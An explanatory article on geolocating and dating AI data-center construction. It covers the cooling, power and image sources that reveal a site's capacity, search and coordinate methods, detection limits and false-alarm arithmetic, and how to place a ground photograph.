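# Geolocating and dating data-center construction from satellite and ground imagery

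## What a data center shows from outside, and which images record it

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the demand of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with that of Seattle. Owners don't publicize every project, and outsiders can't verify the dates and capacities in a press release from the release alone. Researchers therefore use satellite images, aerial photographs, drone footage and roadside photographs to work out where a site is, when each part of it was built, and roughly how much computing it can hold.

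The methods for locating and dating images come largely from people who investigate wars. Geolocation means establishing the exact place an image shows, or where the camera stood. Chronolocation means using visible details, such as shadows or a building's stage of construction, to establish when an image was taken. An investigator who finds a video of an air strike online cannot trust its caption, but can compare the landmarks in it with other images of the supposed place. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat describes Google Earth as an essential tool for that comparison, and Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, notes that geolocation has been widely used to establish where strikes fell in Ukraine. Investigators usually locate an image before dating it, because they need the latitude and longitude to work out the time of day from a shadow. This is one reason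 *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), treats geolocation as the prerequisite. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) cites Bellingcat's use of shadows in investigating the killing of two Armenian men in Nagorno-Karabakh.

A data center is in some ways easier to geolocate and date than an air strike. It is enormous, it stays in place, and its stage of construction helps show when an image was taken. Its computing capacity is harder to estimate, because the computers are indoors and only the machinery that serves them is visible.

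### Electricity in, heat out

High-voltage lines carry grid power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for use at the site. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray slab with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and metal conductors. Elsewhere it may be a plain building with cables coming out, as in China (Epoch AI, *Methodology*) and the United Arab Emirates, where heat is one reason to put substations indoors (Federation of American Scientists, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*). A switchyard looks much the same but generally has no transformers, because it only routes power.

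Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, often because a full grid connection takes longer. Abilene was to start on gas and expand using grid power. From above, gas turbines appear as rows of large units with cylindrical exhaust stacks. Backup generators are smaller and usually diesel. They look like parked containers in long, regular rows beside the halls, and they have no fans on top. They run when the main supply fails, and in the United States they can hardly run more than that because of pollution limits. Epoch AI points out that generators on a gigawatt scale could pass the federal threshold of 100 tons of pollutants a year within a few hours.

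The electricity goes to the data halls, the large buildings with flat and often pale roofs that hold the servers. A hall looks like a warehouse except for the equipment around it, since a warehouse has little outside but truck bays along its walls. In an AI hall, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over 2 m tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

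Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, and the heat has to leave. In a modern AI hall a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up heat and passes it to a loop of water, and the water carries it out of the server rooms. From there it commonly takes one of two routes:

- An air-cooled chiller, a box-shaped unit with many small fans on top, cools the water by refrigeration and releases the heat into the air.
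- A water-cooled chiller, usually indoors, moves the heat into another loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower outside. The tower has a few large fans and releases the heat by evaporating some of the water.

At these power densities, the cooling equipment that releases the heat almost always has to stand outdoors, around the halls or on their roofs, where a camera can record it. But several kinds of cooling unit look alike from above, and misidentifying one can badly distort a power estimate.

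Fans matter to people who want to know about chips because a site's cooling capacity indicates its IT power. IT power is the capacity available to servers and network equipment, in megawatts (MW), and facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 has 120 MW of facility power. Its cooling plant must remove the servers' 100 MW plus the heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is between 100 and 120 MW. Estimating cooling capacity from outside therefore narrows IT power to a fairly small range. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the group often has little direct information about power, and that cooling is a useful way to estimate it.

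Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are hard to extract. They are right that images taken from outside don't show the chips. The estimates depend on capacity, meaning what the plant could support, and inferring the chips from that capacity requires other evidence. The one small exception is that an image of the open foundations, taken before the roof closes, may show how the builder has planned the rows of racks.

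### The available images

Ground sample distance is the width on the ground that one image pixel covers, so a smaller figure means finer detail. Ground sample distance and image price both vary more than a hundredfold among the sources researchers use.

Most construction histories begin with Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. Ferran Gascon's *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (2025) lists pixels as small as 10 m, a pass every five days at the equator, always at about 10:30 a.m. local time, and free data. Clouds spoil many passes. eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2* says the mission aims for a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, which is a better guide than the five-day figure to how closely one can date a new roof. An older satellite currently adds images, but its extension runs only until December 31, 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2A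 Extension Campaign*.

For finer detail, researchers buy commercial images, mostly from Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus and usually through resellers. They can buy an existing image from the archive or pay more for a tasked image, which is a new one taken to order. The Federation of American Scientists calls recent high-resolution images often prohibitively expensive, at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. That was fair for buyers who faced large minimum orders, and it still is with some sellers. In the January 2026 price list of the reseller LandInfo (2026), a 30 cm color archive image from Vantor's satellites costs $25.50 per square kilometer with a 25 km² minimum, or at least $637.50. A new 30 cm image from Airbus costs $32.50 per square kilometer with a 100 km² minimum, or at least $3,250.

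SkyWatch, the reseller that Epoch AI mostly uses, lists starting prices in *Pricing* of $19 per square kilometer for an archive image of 30 to 49 cm resolution and $29 for a new one, with a minimum of 1 km². At those starting rates, an image of the whole Abilene campus, which covers about 3.5 km², costs about $67 from the archive or $102 new, and a year of new monthly images would cost roughly $1,200. The final price depends on the provider and the resolution, but a small research group or a local newspaper can now afford to monitor a site.

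The finest figures on such lists can overstate the detail a satellite recorded. LandInfo sells a 15 cm "HD" product made by resampling 30 cm satellite images to a finer grid, which makes edges look crisper but adds no new observation. Satellogic (2026), an operator with about 20 satellites and more than one pass a day at the equator, likewise quotes 50 cm for its processed images and 70 cm for the native pixels.

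Google Earth has a large free archive of detailed images, but users cannot choose when the images are taken, and it does not display their exact resolution. The Federation of American Scientists' report includes six Google Earth images of one construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with gaps of 13 days to more than six months between them. A researcher needs each image's acquisition date, which is the date and time the sensor recorded it, rather than the date someone published it.

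Aircraft fly lower than satellites and record finer detail. Survey companies such as Vexcel sell aerial images with pixels of 10 cm or less, but only for the places and dates they have flown. A chartered flight can photograph a chosen site on a chosen date, including from the side. In March 2025, a photographer flying for an environmental law group photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15. Drones can get closer still, and Epoch AI uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment and judge whether a site is operating.

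Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, day and night. The British company SatVu opened its HotSat-2 satellite to routine orders on June 29, 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). UP42's marketplace page *SatVu*, whose sample image shows a data center in Abilene, lists 3.5 m pixels, a daily revisit, and a position error of up to 200 m for the basic product and 15 m for the temperature product. An error of 200 m can put the heat on the wrong building, so an analyst has to align the basic product with an ordinary image before attributing the heat to a building.

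Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can image a site through cloud and in darkness. Images from Europe's Sentinel-1 are free, and eoPortal gives their best resolution as 5 m. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Europe’s Copernicus Radar Constellation Reaches Full Strength With Sentinel-1D Activation* (2026) describes a plan for a six-day cycle from mid-2026. Metal edges appear bright in a radar image and smooth asphalt appears black, so radar may help to date a steel frame in a cloudy winter, but it is poorly suited to counting fans. The Federation of American Scientists still lists radar as a subject for future research on data centers.

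Photographs and video from the ground come from workers, neighbors, reporters and the companies. They can show the sides of equipment, and sometimes a nameplate, which no satellite records. They tend to lack a reliable place or date, so the conflict investigators' methods are needed to locate and date them.

The prices below are starting rates. Those for commercial radar come from SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), the August 2025 list of another reseller.

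| Source | Pixel or resolution | How often | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | every 5 days, less clouds | free |
| Sentinel-1 radar | 5 m at best | every 6 days | free |
| Google Earth | varies | irregular | free |
| Commercial satellite | 50–99 cm | daily or better from some fleets | $10/km² archive, $12/km² new (SkyWatch) |
| Commercial satellite | 30–49 cm | to order | $19/km² archive, $29/km² new (SkyWatch) |
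| Survey aircraft | under 10 cm | when a survey flew | $67/km², archive only (SkyWatch) |
| Drone | 2.8 cm | to order | $45 per 0.1 km², minimum $225 (SkyWatch) |
| Commercial radar | 25 cm–1 m | to order | $675–$3,250 per 5 × 5 km scene (SkyFi) |
| Thermal satellite | 3.5 m | daily | 56,900 credits archive, 113,700 new, per scene (UP42) |

### What a given pixel size allows

An object's width divided by the ground sample distance gives the number of pixels across it. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI found cooling towers with fans 5.5 m in diameter. In a 30 cm image, such a fan spans 5.5 / 0.3, or about 18 pixels, which is enough to recognize a circle and measure its diameter to within a pixel or two, an error of roughly 5 to 10 percent. In a Sentinel-2 image, the same fan spans about half a pixel. It covers about 24 m² of the 100 m² averaged into one pixel, so it only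 slightly changes that pixel's shade.

The small fans on an air-cooled chiller are much harder to distinguish. They are typically a little under a meter across, so each spans about three pixels at 30 cm resolution and fewer than two at 50 cm, where neighboring fans blur together. Epoch AI recommends images of 30 cm or finer for counting fans, while the Federation of American Scientists says that these fans generally become distinct only at resolutions better than 30 cm. Whether a 30 cm image separates the fans depends on haze, sunlight and the off-nadir angle, which is how far from straight down the satellite was looking. A larger angle makes tall objects lean in the image and makes each pixel cover more ground. LandInfo's standard terms for new Vantor images allow up to 20 degrees, at which a nominal 30 cm pixel covers about 34 cm.

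In the table below only the 5.5 m fan is a measured size. The other widths are round typical values.

| Feature | Width | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 50 cm | Pixels at 30 cm | Coarsest useful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land or finished roof | 100 m | 10 | 200 | 333 | 10 m |
| Cooling-tower fan | 5.5 m | 0.55 | 11 | 18 | 50 cm |
| Substation transformer | 5 m | 0.5 | 10 | 17 | 50 cm |
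| Backup generator | 3 m | 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chiller, whole unit | 2.4 m | 0.24 | 5 | 8 | 50 cm |
| Single fan on an air-cooled chiller | 0.9 m | 0.09 | 2 | 3 | 30 cm or finer |

Free images are good for dating the earthworks and the building shell, but of little use for assessing the equipment that power estimates are based on. A series of images of one site often combines many free Sentinel-2 scenes, to follow the construction, with a few expensive images, to count the equipment.

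### Who does this work

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs the main public database, *Frontier Data Centers* (2025), which is available as a map, a table and a download and is free to reuse with credit. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which draws on the database, counted 96 sites in it on November 18, 2026. Entries give estimates of power, computing and cost, along with the kinds of evidence behind them. For instance, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the IT power of an xAI site in Memphis at 946 MW as of August 2026, based on satellite and drone images, the cooling model and company disclosures. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, up from 15 percent in November 2025.

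The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, has published a guide to reading the images that uses Ajman and Colossus as worked examples. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, also helped annotate Epoch AI's images, and the guide takes its power estimates for Colossus from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two sources is not independent confirmation.

Two companies sell similar work. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 facilities for its *Datacenter Industry Model*, using permits, property records, public-records requests and satellite images, with computer vision to speed up the reading. It sells the model to cloud companies, chip makers and investors as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates, and gives the price on request. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), a public sample of this work, includes a sheet of pictures of 40 campuses,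 with more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027, but omits the site-by-site detail that customers receive.

SynMax's *Is the power plant your model says is coming online next year* markets the company's Vulcan product to energy traders and forecasters. Vulcan uses weekly satellite images, which now cover 886 data-center campuses, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* To argue for using imagery instead of announcements, SynMax cites 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that an industry database in September 2025 expected to be online by the end of June 2026. By SynMax's count, 5.5 gigawatts came online on time. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* offers a thermal drone survey of a single site for $1,000, including the raw footage.

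## Finding a site from above

Almost every search for a data center begins with text. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. The New York Times first alerted the group to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and the data company Aterio reported a site in Goodnight, Texas. Public directories include Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that their completeness and accuracy vary.

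Such leads often give only a city or a county. Finding the building then mostly means looking at images in a sensible order, starting with the coarse, free ones.

### From a county to a building

The lead in Epoch AI's example, Madison County, Mississippi, was a public announcement. Amazon said it planned to spend $10 billion on two data center complexes in the state and was working with the Madison County Economic Development Authority. Site Selection's *Amazon Delivers Record Package to Mississippi* dates the announcement to late January 2024 and mentions a state "mega-site" of more than 1,000 acres in the county.

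A searcher can use the acreage to estimate how large the site will look in an image. A thousand acres is about 4 km², or a square 2 km on a side. The county covers roughly 1,900 km², so the site occupies about 1/500 of it. In a Sentinel-2 image, that square would be 200 pixels across, which is easy to notice once the trees are gone.

Epoch AI viewed a large part of the county in Google Earth and saw a big patch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, the researchers found buildings that could be data centers. In higher-resolution aerial photographs from Vexcel, the buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

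Researchers identify a data center from above mainly by comparing it with known ones. Cleared land might become a car factory or a housing estate, and a large pale roof with no cooling or power equipment around it might belong to a warehouse. But big companies tend to build the same hall repeatedly, so a hall that researchers have already identified can serve as a template for recognizing the next. The method is weaker for a company's first site or after a change of design.

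Google Earth's image of Madison County was recent enough to include the clearing. Elsewhere its newest image may predate the project, in which case Sentinel-2 is the better place to start. In slides for a webinar on finding data centers by satellite, CPR (2026) uses a short script for this step. The user enters a county and a center point. The script cuts out a tile 6 km on a side, searches a 30-day window for an image with little cloud, and fetches an image from 12 months earlier for comparison. Covering Madison County would take at least 53 tiles, and somewhat more because its borders are irregular. One person could look through that many pairs of images in an afternoon.

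The gap of 12 months keeps the season the same. Otherwise a winter field beside a summer field would look like a construction site. A searcher can also compute the change instead of judging it by eye, using the Normalized Difference Vegetation Index, which Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, applies to Sentinel-2 images of data-center sites:

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

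NIR and Red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Living leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb most red light. For example, a pasture that reflects 40 percent of near-infrared and 5 percent of red light has an index of 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. Bare soil that reflects 30 percent of near-infrared and 20 percent of red light has an index of 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2. A drop of that size across 4 km² is easy to see. Plowing a field produces the same drop, so the searcher has to check whether the vegetation grows back in later months. The index is of little help in a desert, where there was no vegetation to clear.

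Amazon has two campuses in Madison County, and Epoch AI doesn't specify which one its search example shows. The magazine report puts both on the same mega-site, but the Mississippi Free Press' *Amazon Is Expanding Data Centers in Central Mississippi, Governor Announces* places one in Ridgeland and the other in nearby Canton. Epoch AI estimates 284 MW of IT power for the Canton campus (*Amazon Madison Mega Site*) and 228 MW for the Ridgeland campus (*Amazon Ridgeland*). When a lead mentions two complexes, finding one doesn't complete the search. A researcher who stopped after finding either campus would have missed roughly half of Amazon's capacity in the county.

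An analyst can find a site in satellite imagery too early to tell that it will become a data center. For example, the Federation of American Scientists has an image of the Ajman site from May 3, 2024, more than five months before the developer announced the start of the project. The only signs of development in it are two fenced construction yards and some temporary white storage units.

Finding one site can also lead to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks, so the land around a known data center, or along the high-voltage lines that feed it, is a better place to look than a random spot in the same county.

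When buildings are clustered, researchers have to decide which ones count as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that are near each other, run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It generally treats "near" as less than 10 km, but sets no hard limit. Two researchers can therefore agree about every building in a business park and still report different numbers of data centers.

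When the images aren't enough to locate a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more precise address. Applications for air-quality permits are particularly useful because they may include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Epoch AI then uses the images to confirm that something is being built at that address.

### Fixing the coordinates

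The product of the search is a pair of coordinates that another person can use to find the same building. The Federation of American Scientists gives the position of Amazon's Madison Mega Site as 32°35′46.34″ N, 90°5′40.50″ W. Most mapping software works in decimal degrees, so the minutes have to be divided by 60 and the seconds by 3,600:

32 + 35/60 + 46.34/3,600 = 32.59621

90 + 5/60 + 40.50/3,600 = 90.09458, with a minus sign because the site is west of Greenwich

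The order of latitude and longitude causes more trouble than the arithmetic. People usually give latitude first, as Google Earth does, but a lot of software, including CPR's script, takes longitude first. The script's sample point in North Carolina is −77.690599, 35.920392, and reading the first number as the latitude puts it in Antarctica. That mistake is obvious, but dropping the minus sign from the longitude of the Mississippi site moves it to western China, which is harder to notice in a database that also covers China.

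Five decimal places of a degree, or about a meter, are plenty for a data center's coordinates. One second of latitude is about 31 m on the ground, so a hundredth of a second is about 31 cm, and satellite images are not positioned that accurately. The operator calculates where each pixel belongs from the satellite's position, the direction of its camera and a model of the terrain, and small errors in any of these shift the image. In Google Earth, the same road junction can move by several meters between images from different dates.

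An offset of a few meters matters when a researcher overlays two images to see whether a row of chillers has grown. It won't lead anyone to the wrong building, since a hall may be hundreds of meters long. To correct the offset, the researcher picks several fixed points near the site that are visible in both images, such as road junctions or the corners of old parking lots, and measures how far each appears to have moved. If they have all moved 8 m east in the newer image, the researcher shifts that image 8 m west. If they have moved by different amounts, the terrain model is probably wrong, and a single shift won't fix the problem.

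The fixed points should be at ground level, because processing usually corrects an image for the height of the land but not for the apparent lean of buildings. The top of a wall appears shifted sideways by its height times the tangent of the off-nadir angle, which is about 5.5 m for a 15 m hall at 20 degrees. In an image taken from the opposite side at the same angle, the shift is reversed, so the coordinates of a roof corner can differ by about 11 m between the two images.

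Location errors are much larger in China. GPS receivers and the images in Google Earth use a worldwide coordinate system called WGS-84, but Chinese regulations require maps published in the country to use another system, GCJ-02. It shifts every point by an amount that varies from place to place, commonly between 100 and 700 m. The map service Baidu adds a further shift. Streets and markers on a Chinese map still line up because they are shifted together, but copying a coordinate from one system to the other without converting it gives the wrong location. The same mismatch explains why the streets of a Chinese city often don't line up with the satellite image in Google Maps.

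The GCJ-02 offset is about 565 m at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. The Federation of American Scientists gives the site's position, from a Google image, as 41°11′34.73″ N, 114°41′53.37″ E. The formula that open-source conversion programs use for GCJ-02 moves that point about 530 m east and 195 m north, far enough to put it on a different building. The same programs can reverse the shift to within a few meters if the researcher knows which system a coordinate came from. Researchers therefore need to convert an address or coordinate from a Chinese permit, news story or map link before looking it up in Google Earth, and the streets around the result should match the Chinese map.

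### Searching without a lead

Everything so far has relied on a lead. It is disputed whether anyone could find data centers just by searching images of a whole country.

A Federation of American Scientists report warns that searching satellite imagery for data centers from scratch may not be feasible, even for the sites it covers, which are at least 50 to 100 MW, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. A substation next to a large hall doesn't settle the question, since it may serve an unrelated neighbor. Automated detection would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, and the report describes practical implementation as "primarily conceptual at present".

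In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on verifying international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are much more confident, writing that satellite surveillance "reliably detects facilities above 10 MW" but might fail below that. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, each being the peak 8-bit computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The sites that the Federation of American Scientists considers hard to find are far larger than 10 MW.

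In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released a classifier, a program that decides whether a building is a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

This is weaker evidence than "reliably" suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were 30, a program that misses 9.5 percent of large data centers would still find them all about one time in 20. The evidence about small sites is weaker still, since a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. The point at which detection fails could be anywhere between 3.2 MW, the size of the largest site missed, and 10 MW, because the sample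 had no sites in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the reliance on a single analysis among their paper's limitations and note that it doesn't establish how small a detectable site can be. A more thorough effort might find smaller ones. They also weaken their wording from "reliably" to "mostly detectable" by the end of their analysis.

Cooling equipment provides a physical reason for a detection threshold somewhere around 10 MW. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 m² of building but needs large water-cooled chiller plants or cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. At 1 MW the usual equipment is an air-cooled chiller, which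 hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100 kW site fits in a 12 m container with ordinary air conditioning.

The argument explains well why small sites disappear into the background, but it is less convincing as a guarantee that large ones will stand out. Epoch AI describes a standard Amazon data center that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A program that looks for unusual cooling equipment could miss such a building. A person with a template from Indiana might notice it, but only if they already had a reason to look there.

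The bigger gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. How often a classifier recognizes a data center is only half of what a searcher needs to know. The other half is how often it flags a building that isn't one, because almost all buildings aren't. The share of alarms that turn out to be real is

real share = D × t / (D × t + B × f)

where D is the number of data centers in the area, t is the fraction the program detects, B is the number of other buildings it examines and f is its false-alarm rate.

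A program that detected every data center above 10 MW and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of other buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million buildings. Both rates are generous assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. Even if the million buildings included all of them, between 43 and 75 percent of the alarms would be false.

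| Area searched | Other buildings | False alarms | Data centers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, low estimate | 1 million | 1,000 | 335 | 25% |
| World, high estimate | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,325 | 57% |
| World, low estimate | 10 million | 10,000 | 335 | 3% |
| World, high estimate | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,325 | 12% |
| One county with a lead | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |

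The 2023 estimate is probably too low. It missed some companies' private data centers and some Chinese ones, and construction has boomed since. A newer list, described in Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*, has more than 13,000 facilities in 130 countries, but it includes sites of every size, so it can't replace the count of sites above 10 MW. If the true number were 3,000, three quarters of the alarms in the million-building search would be real.

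The search would still be practical with a thousand false alarms. Someone who spent ten minutes on each flagged building could check the list from a million buildings in six to ten working weeks. Buying a 30 cm archive image for each, at SkyWatch's starting price of $19, would cost between $25,000 and $44,000. With ten million buildings, the checking would take about a year. The program's output is a list of places to check, not a map of data centers, and its length depends on a false-alarm rate that Koopmanschap and Barten don't give. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, every figure in the false-alarm column would be ten times as large.

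Researchers have already searched satellite images worldwide for solar installations. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps solar and wind installations from satellite images, reports that one earlier solar search processed 550 terabytes of images and used a million hours of processor time and 20,000 hours of GPU time. At an assumed $2 per hour, the GPU time would cost only $40,000. Training a model that works across the world's landscapes also takes a large and varied set of labeled examples, and the false positives still need filtering afterwards. Both steps are harder for data centers, because their appearance varies by company and country, while solar panels look much the same everywhere. There are also far fewer data centers to use as training examples.

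A working classifier existed in 2025, so the Federation of American Scientists is too dismissive in calling automated detection mainly conceptual, but its description does fit the search itself. Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is much easier than finding the few hundred or few thousand data centers among all the world's buildings, and Clymer's results are evidence only about recognition. A lead turns the search into the easier task by narrowing the candidates. In the last row of the table, the program is no more accurate than before, but it makes fewer mistakes because it has only 500 buildings to check.

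All of these figures assume an owner who isn't trying to hide, and deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detection at any size.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much searches with leads can find. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the database started in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide, or around 15 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported coverage of 44 percent across 86 sites on September 16, 2026. By December 3, coverage had reached the current 46 percent, across 96 sites.

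The early additions contributed more per site. Going from 13 sites to 86 added 29 percentage points, or 0.4 points per site. The latest ten added two points, or 0.2 per site, though growth at the older sites and in the world total also affects these figures. One would expect a slowdown if the group adds the largest data centers first, as it mostly does. The two-point rise is also much smaller than the width of the 90 percent interval, which runs from 30 to 79 percent.

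That interval is wide because coverage is one estimate divided by another. The numerator is the computing capacity at the 96 sites, which Epoch AI mostly infers from their power. The denominator is the world total, which it builds up from chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the sales database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. An error in the numerator or denominator changes the percentage, and more satellite imagery will not correct the sales figures.

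If the database covers 79 percent of computing capacity, the capacity it misses is about a quarter of what it includes. If it covers 30 percent, the missing capacity is 2.3 times what it includes. The missing capacity is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost nine, although the coverage estimates differ by a factor of less than three.

The 96 sites in the database have a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. If the rest of the world's AI chips use about as much power for the same computing speed, the central estimate leaves 15.1 × 54 / 46, or about 18 GW, outside the database, with an interval of 4 to 35 GW. Sites in the database average 157 MW. If the missing ones average 50 MW, there are around 350 of them at the central estimate, and each would need its own lead, search and confirmation.

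The 46 percent figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI leaves some sites out on purpose. It mostly covers data centers that began operating in 2024 or later and prioritizes large ones, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It acknowledges that data centers below 100 MW could together account for a significant amount of computing. Many of the sites behind the missing 54 percent may be listed in a company's public directory but not yet examined.

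Koopmanschap and Barten start from chip sales. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in their count, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for and put a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing that Microsoft or Google owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, so researchers still have to find where a large share of the world's AI chips are, even though they know who owns them.

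## Placing and dating a photograph or video taken at the site

Once researchers have a site's coordinates, they can compare a photograph with that location. Suppose a neighbor of Amazon's Canton campus posts a phone video of chillers coming off a truck. Even if the video shows a nameplate, researchers need to confirm that the neighbor filmed it at Canton before using it as evidence about the campus. To help date the construction, they also need to work out when the neighbor filmed it.

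Conflict investigators often start from a claim about where a photograph was taken. An anonymous sender once gave Bellingcat a 2013 group photograph from a Russian cruise missile program, supposedly taken at a Ministry of Defense facility called Znamenka 19, and the team had to prove it. In PetaPixel's *A Russian Missile Crew Was Geolocated From Just This Photo* (2022), Bellingcat's Aric Toler says such work begins with picking out the details in the photograph that could be useful.

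### From visible features to a camera position

The useful details at a data center are those that stay in place and are visible from above, such as the corners of halls, power-line towers, substation frames, road junctions, gates and water towers. Trailers, soil heaps and parked machines may be gone by the next satellite pass.

Color is a poor guide, because a field that is green in one image may be brown in the next. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a geolocation that took 19 months. The landscape, filmed in July 2014, was hard to recognize in Google Maps, which combines images from several dates. Google Earth's historical imagery shows the same ground on particular dates, which makes it easier to identify features that don't change with the season. A construction site changes much faster than farmland, so the researcher may have to try several dates before finding an overhead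 image that matches the buildings in the photograph. The date of the best match is also a clue to when the photograph was taken.

The researcher then looks for the listed features in the overhead image. Names and captions can narrow the area first. Global Voices' *Herein Lie the Secrets of Geolocation* (2015) discusses a photograph of a Buk missile launcher in eastern Ukraine. The city, the street and two named places were enough to focus the search, leaving only the angles, trees and road to match. *Building expertise through UGC verification* describes an easier case in a Libyan town with one major road and one mosque on that road. The mosque's minaret, dome and nearby wall matched the satellite image. The investigator then rewatched the whole video and compared everything else in it with the map.

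The features must match in order as well as shape. Their left-to-right order in the photograph should be the same as their clockwise order around the camera's position on the overhead image. If the order matches only in reverse, someone may have mirrored the photograph, and lettering on a truck or sign will show whether they did. The spacing should match too. Two pylons that appear close together in the photograph can be far apart on the ground only if one stands well behind the other.

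To find where the camera stood, the researcher looks for two objects that line up in the photograph, such as a gatepost directly in front of a pylon. On the overhead image, a straight line drawn from the pylon through the gatepost continues through the camera's position. Another pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. A third line should pass through the same point. If it misses by 50 m, the researcher has probably misidentified one of the objects.

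Cropping or zooming a picture doesn't change which objects line up in it. When nothing lines up, the researcher can measure angles instead, provided the picture is uncropped. A phone's main camera covers roughly 70 degrees from side to side, so in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, one degree near the center is about 50 pixels. The angle between two objects at known locations puts the camera somewhere on a circular arc, and the angle to a third object gives a second arc that crosses the first at the camera's position.

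An error in a bearing matters more at a distance. It moves the line sideways by

sideways error = distance × tan(error in bearing)

so an error of 1 degree at 500 m is about 9 m. The angle at which the lines cross matters as well. If they cross at right angles and one of them is off by 9 m, the camera position is off by 9 m. If they cross at only 20 degrees, the same error slides the position about 25 m along the other line.

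The choice of objects also affects the error. Suppose the researcher can place each object on the overhead image to within 1 m. If the gatepost is 100 m from the camera and the pylon is 500 m away, the line misses the camera by at most 1.5 m. If they are 400 m and 500 m away, it can miss by up to 9 m, because the researcher has to extend a 100 m line by another 400 m to reach the camera. Pairing a near object with a distant one therefore works best. The lines should run through the base of each object, since tall objects appear to lean in satellite images.

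Bellingcat's *About Maps and Satellites* distinguishes an image's absolute accuracy, whether each pixel is in the right place on Earth, from its relative accuracy, whether the distances between objects in it are correct. Sightlines depend on relative accuracy. If the whole image is 5 m too far east, the halls and the estimated camera position are both off by the same amount, so the researcher still knows which side of which hall the camera was on.

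Researchers usually work out the camera's position so that they can locate the objects in the picture. From that position, they can draw a bearing to each object. They can then identify a row of chillers behind a fence as a particular row beside a particular hall, and look for it in satellite images from other dates.

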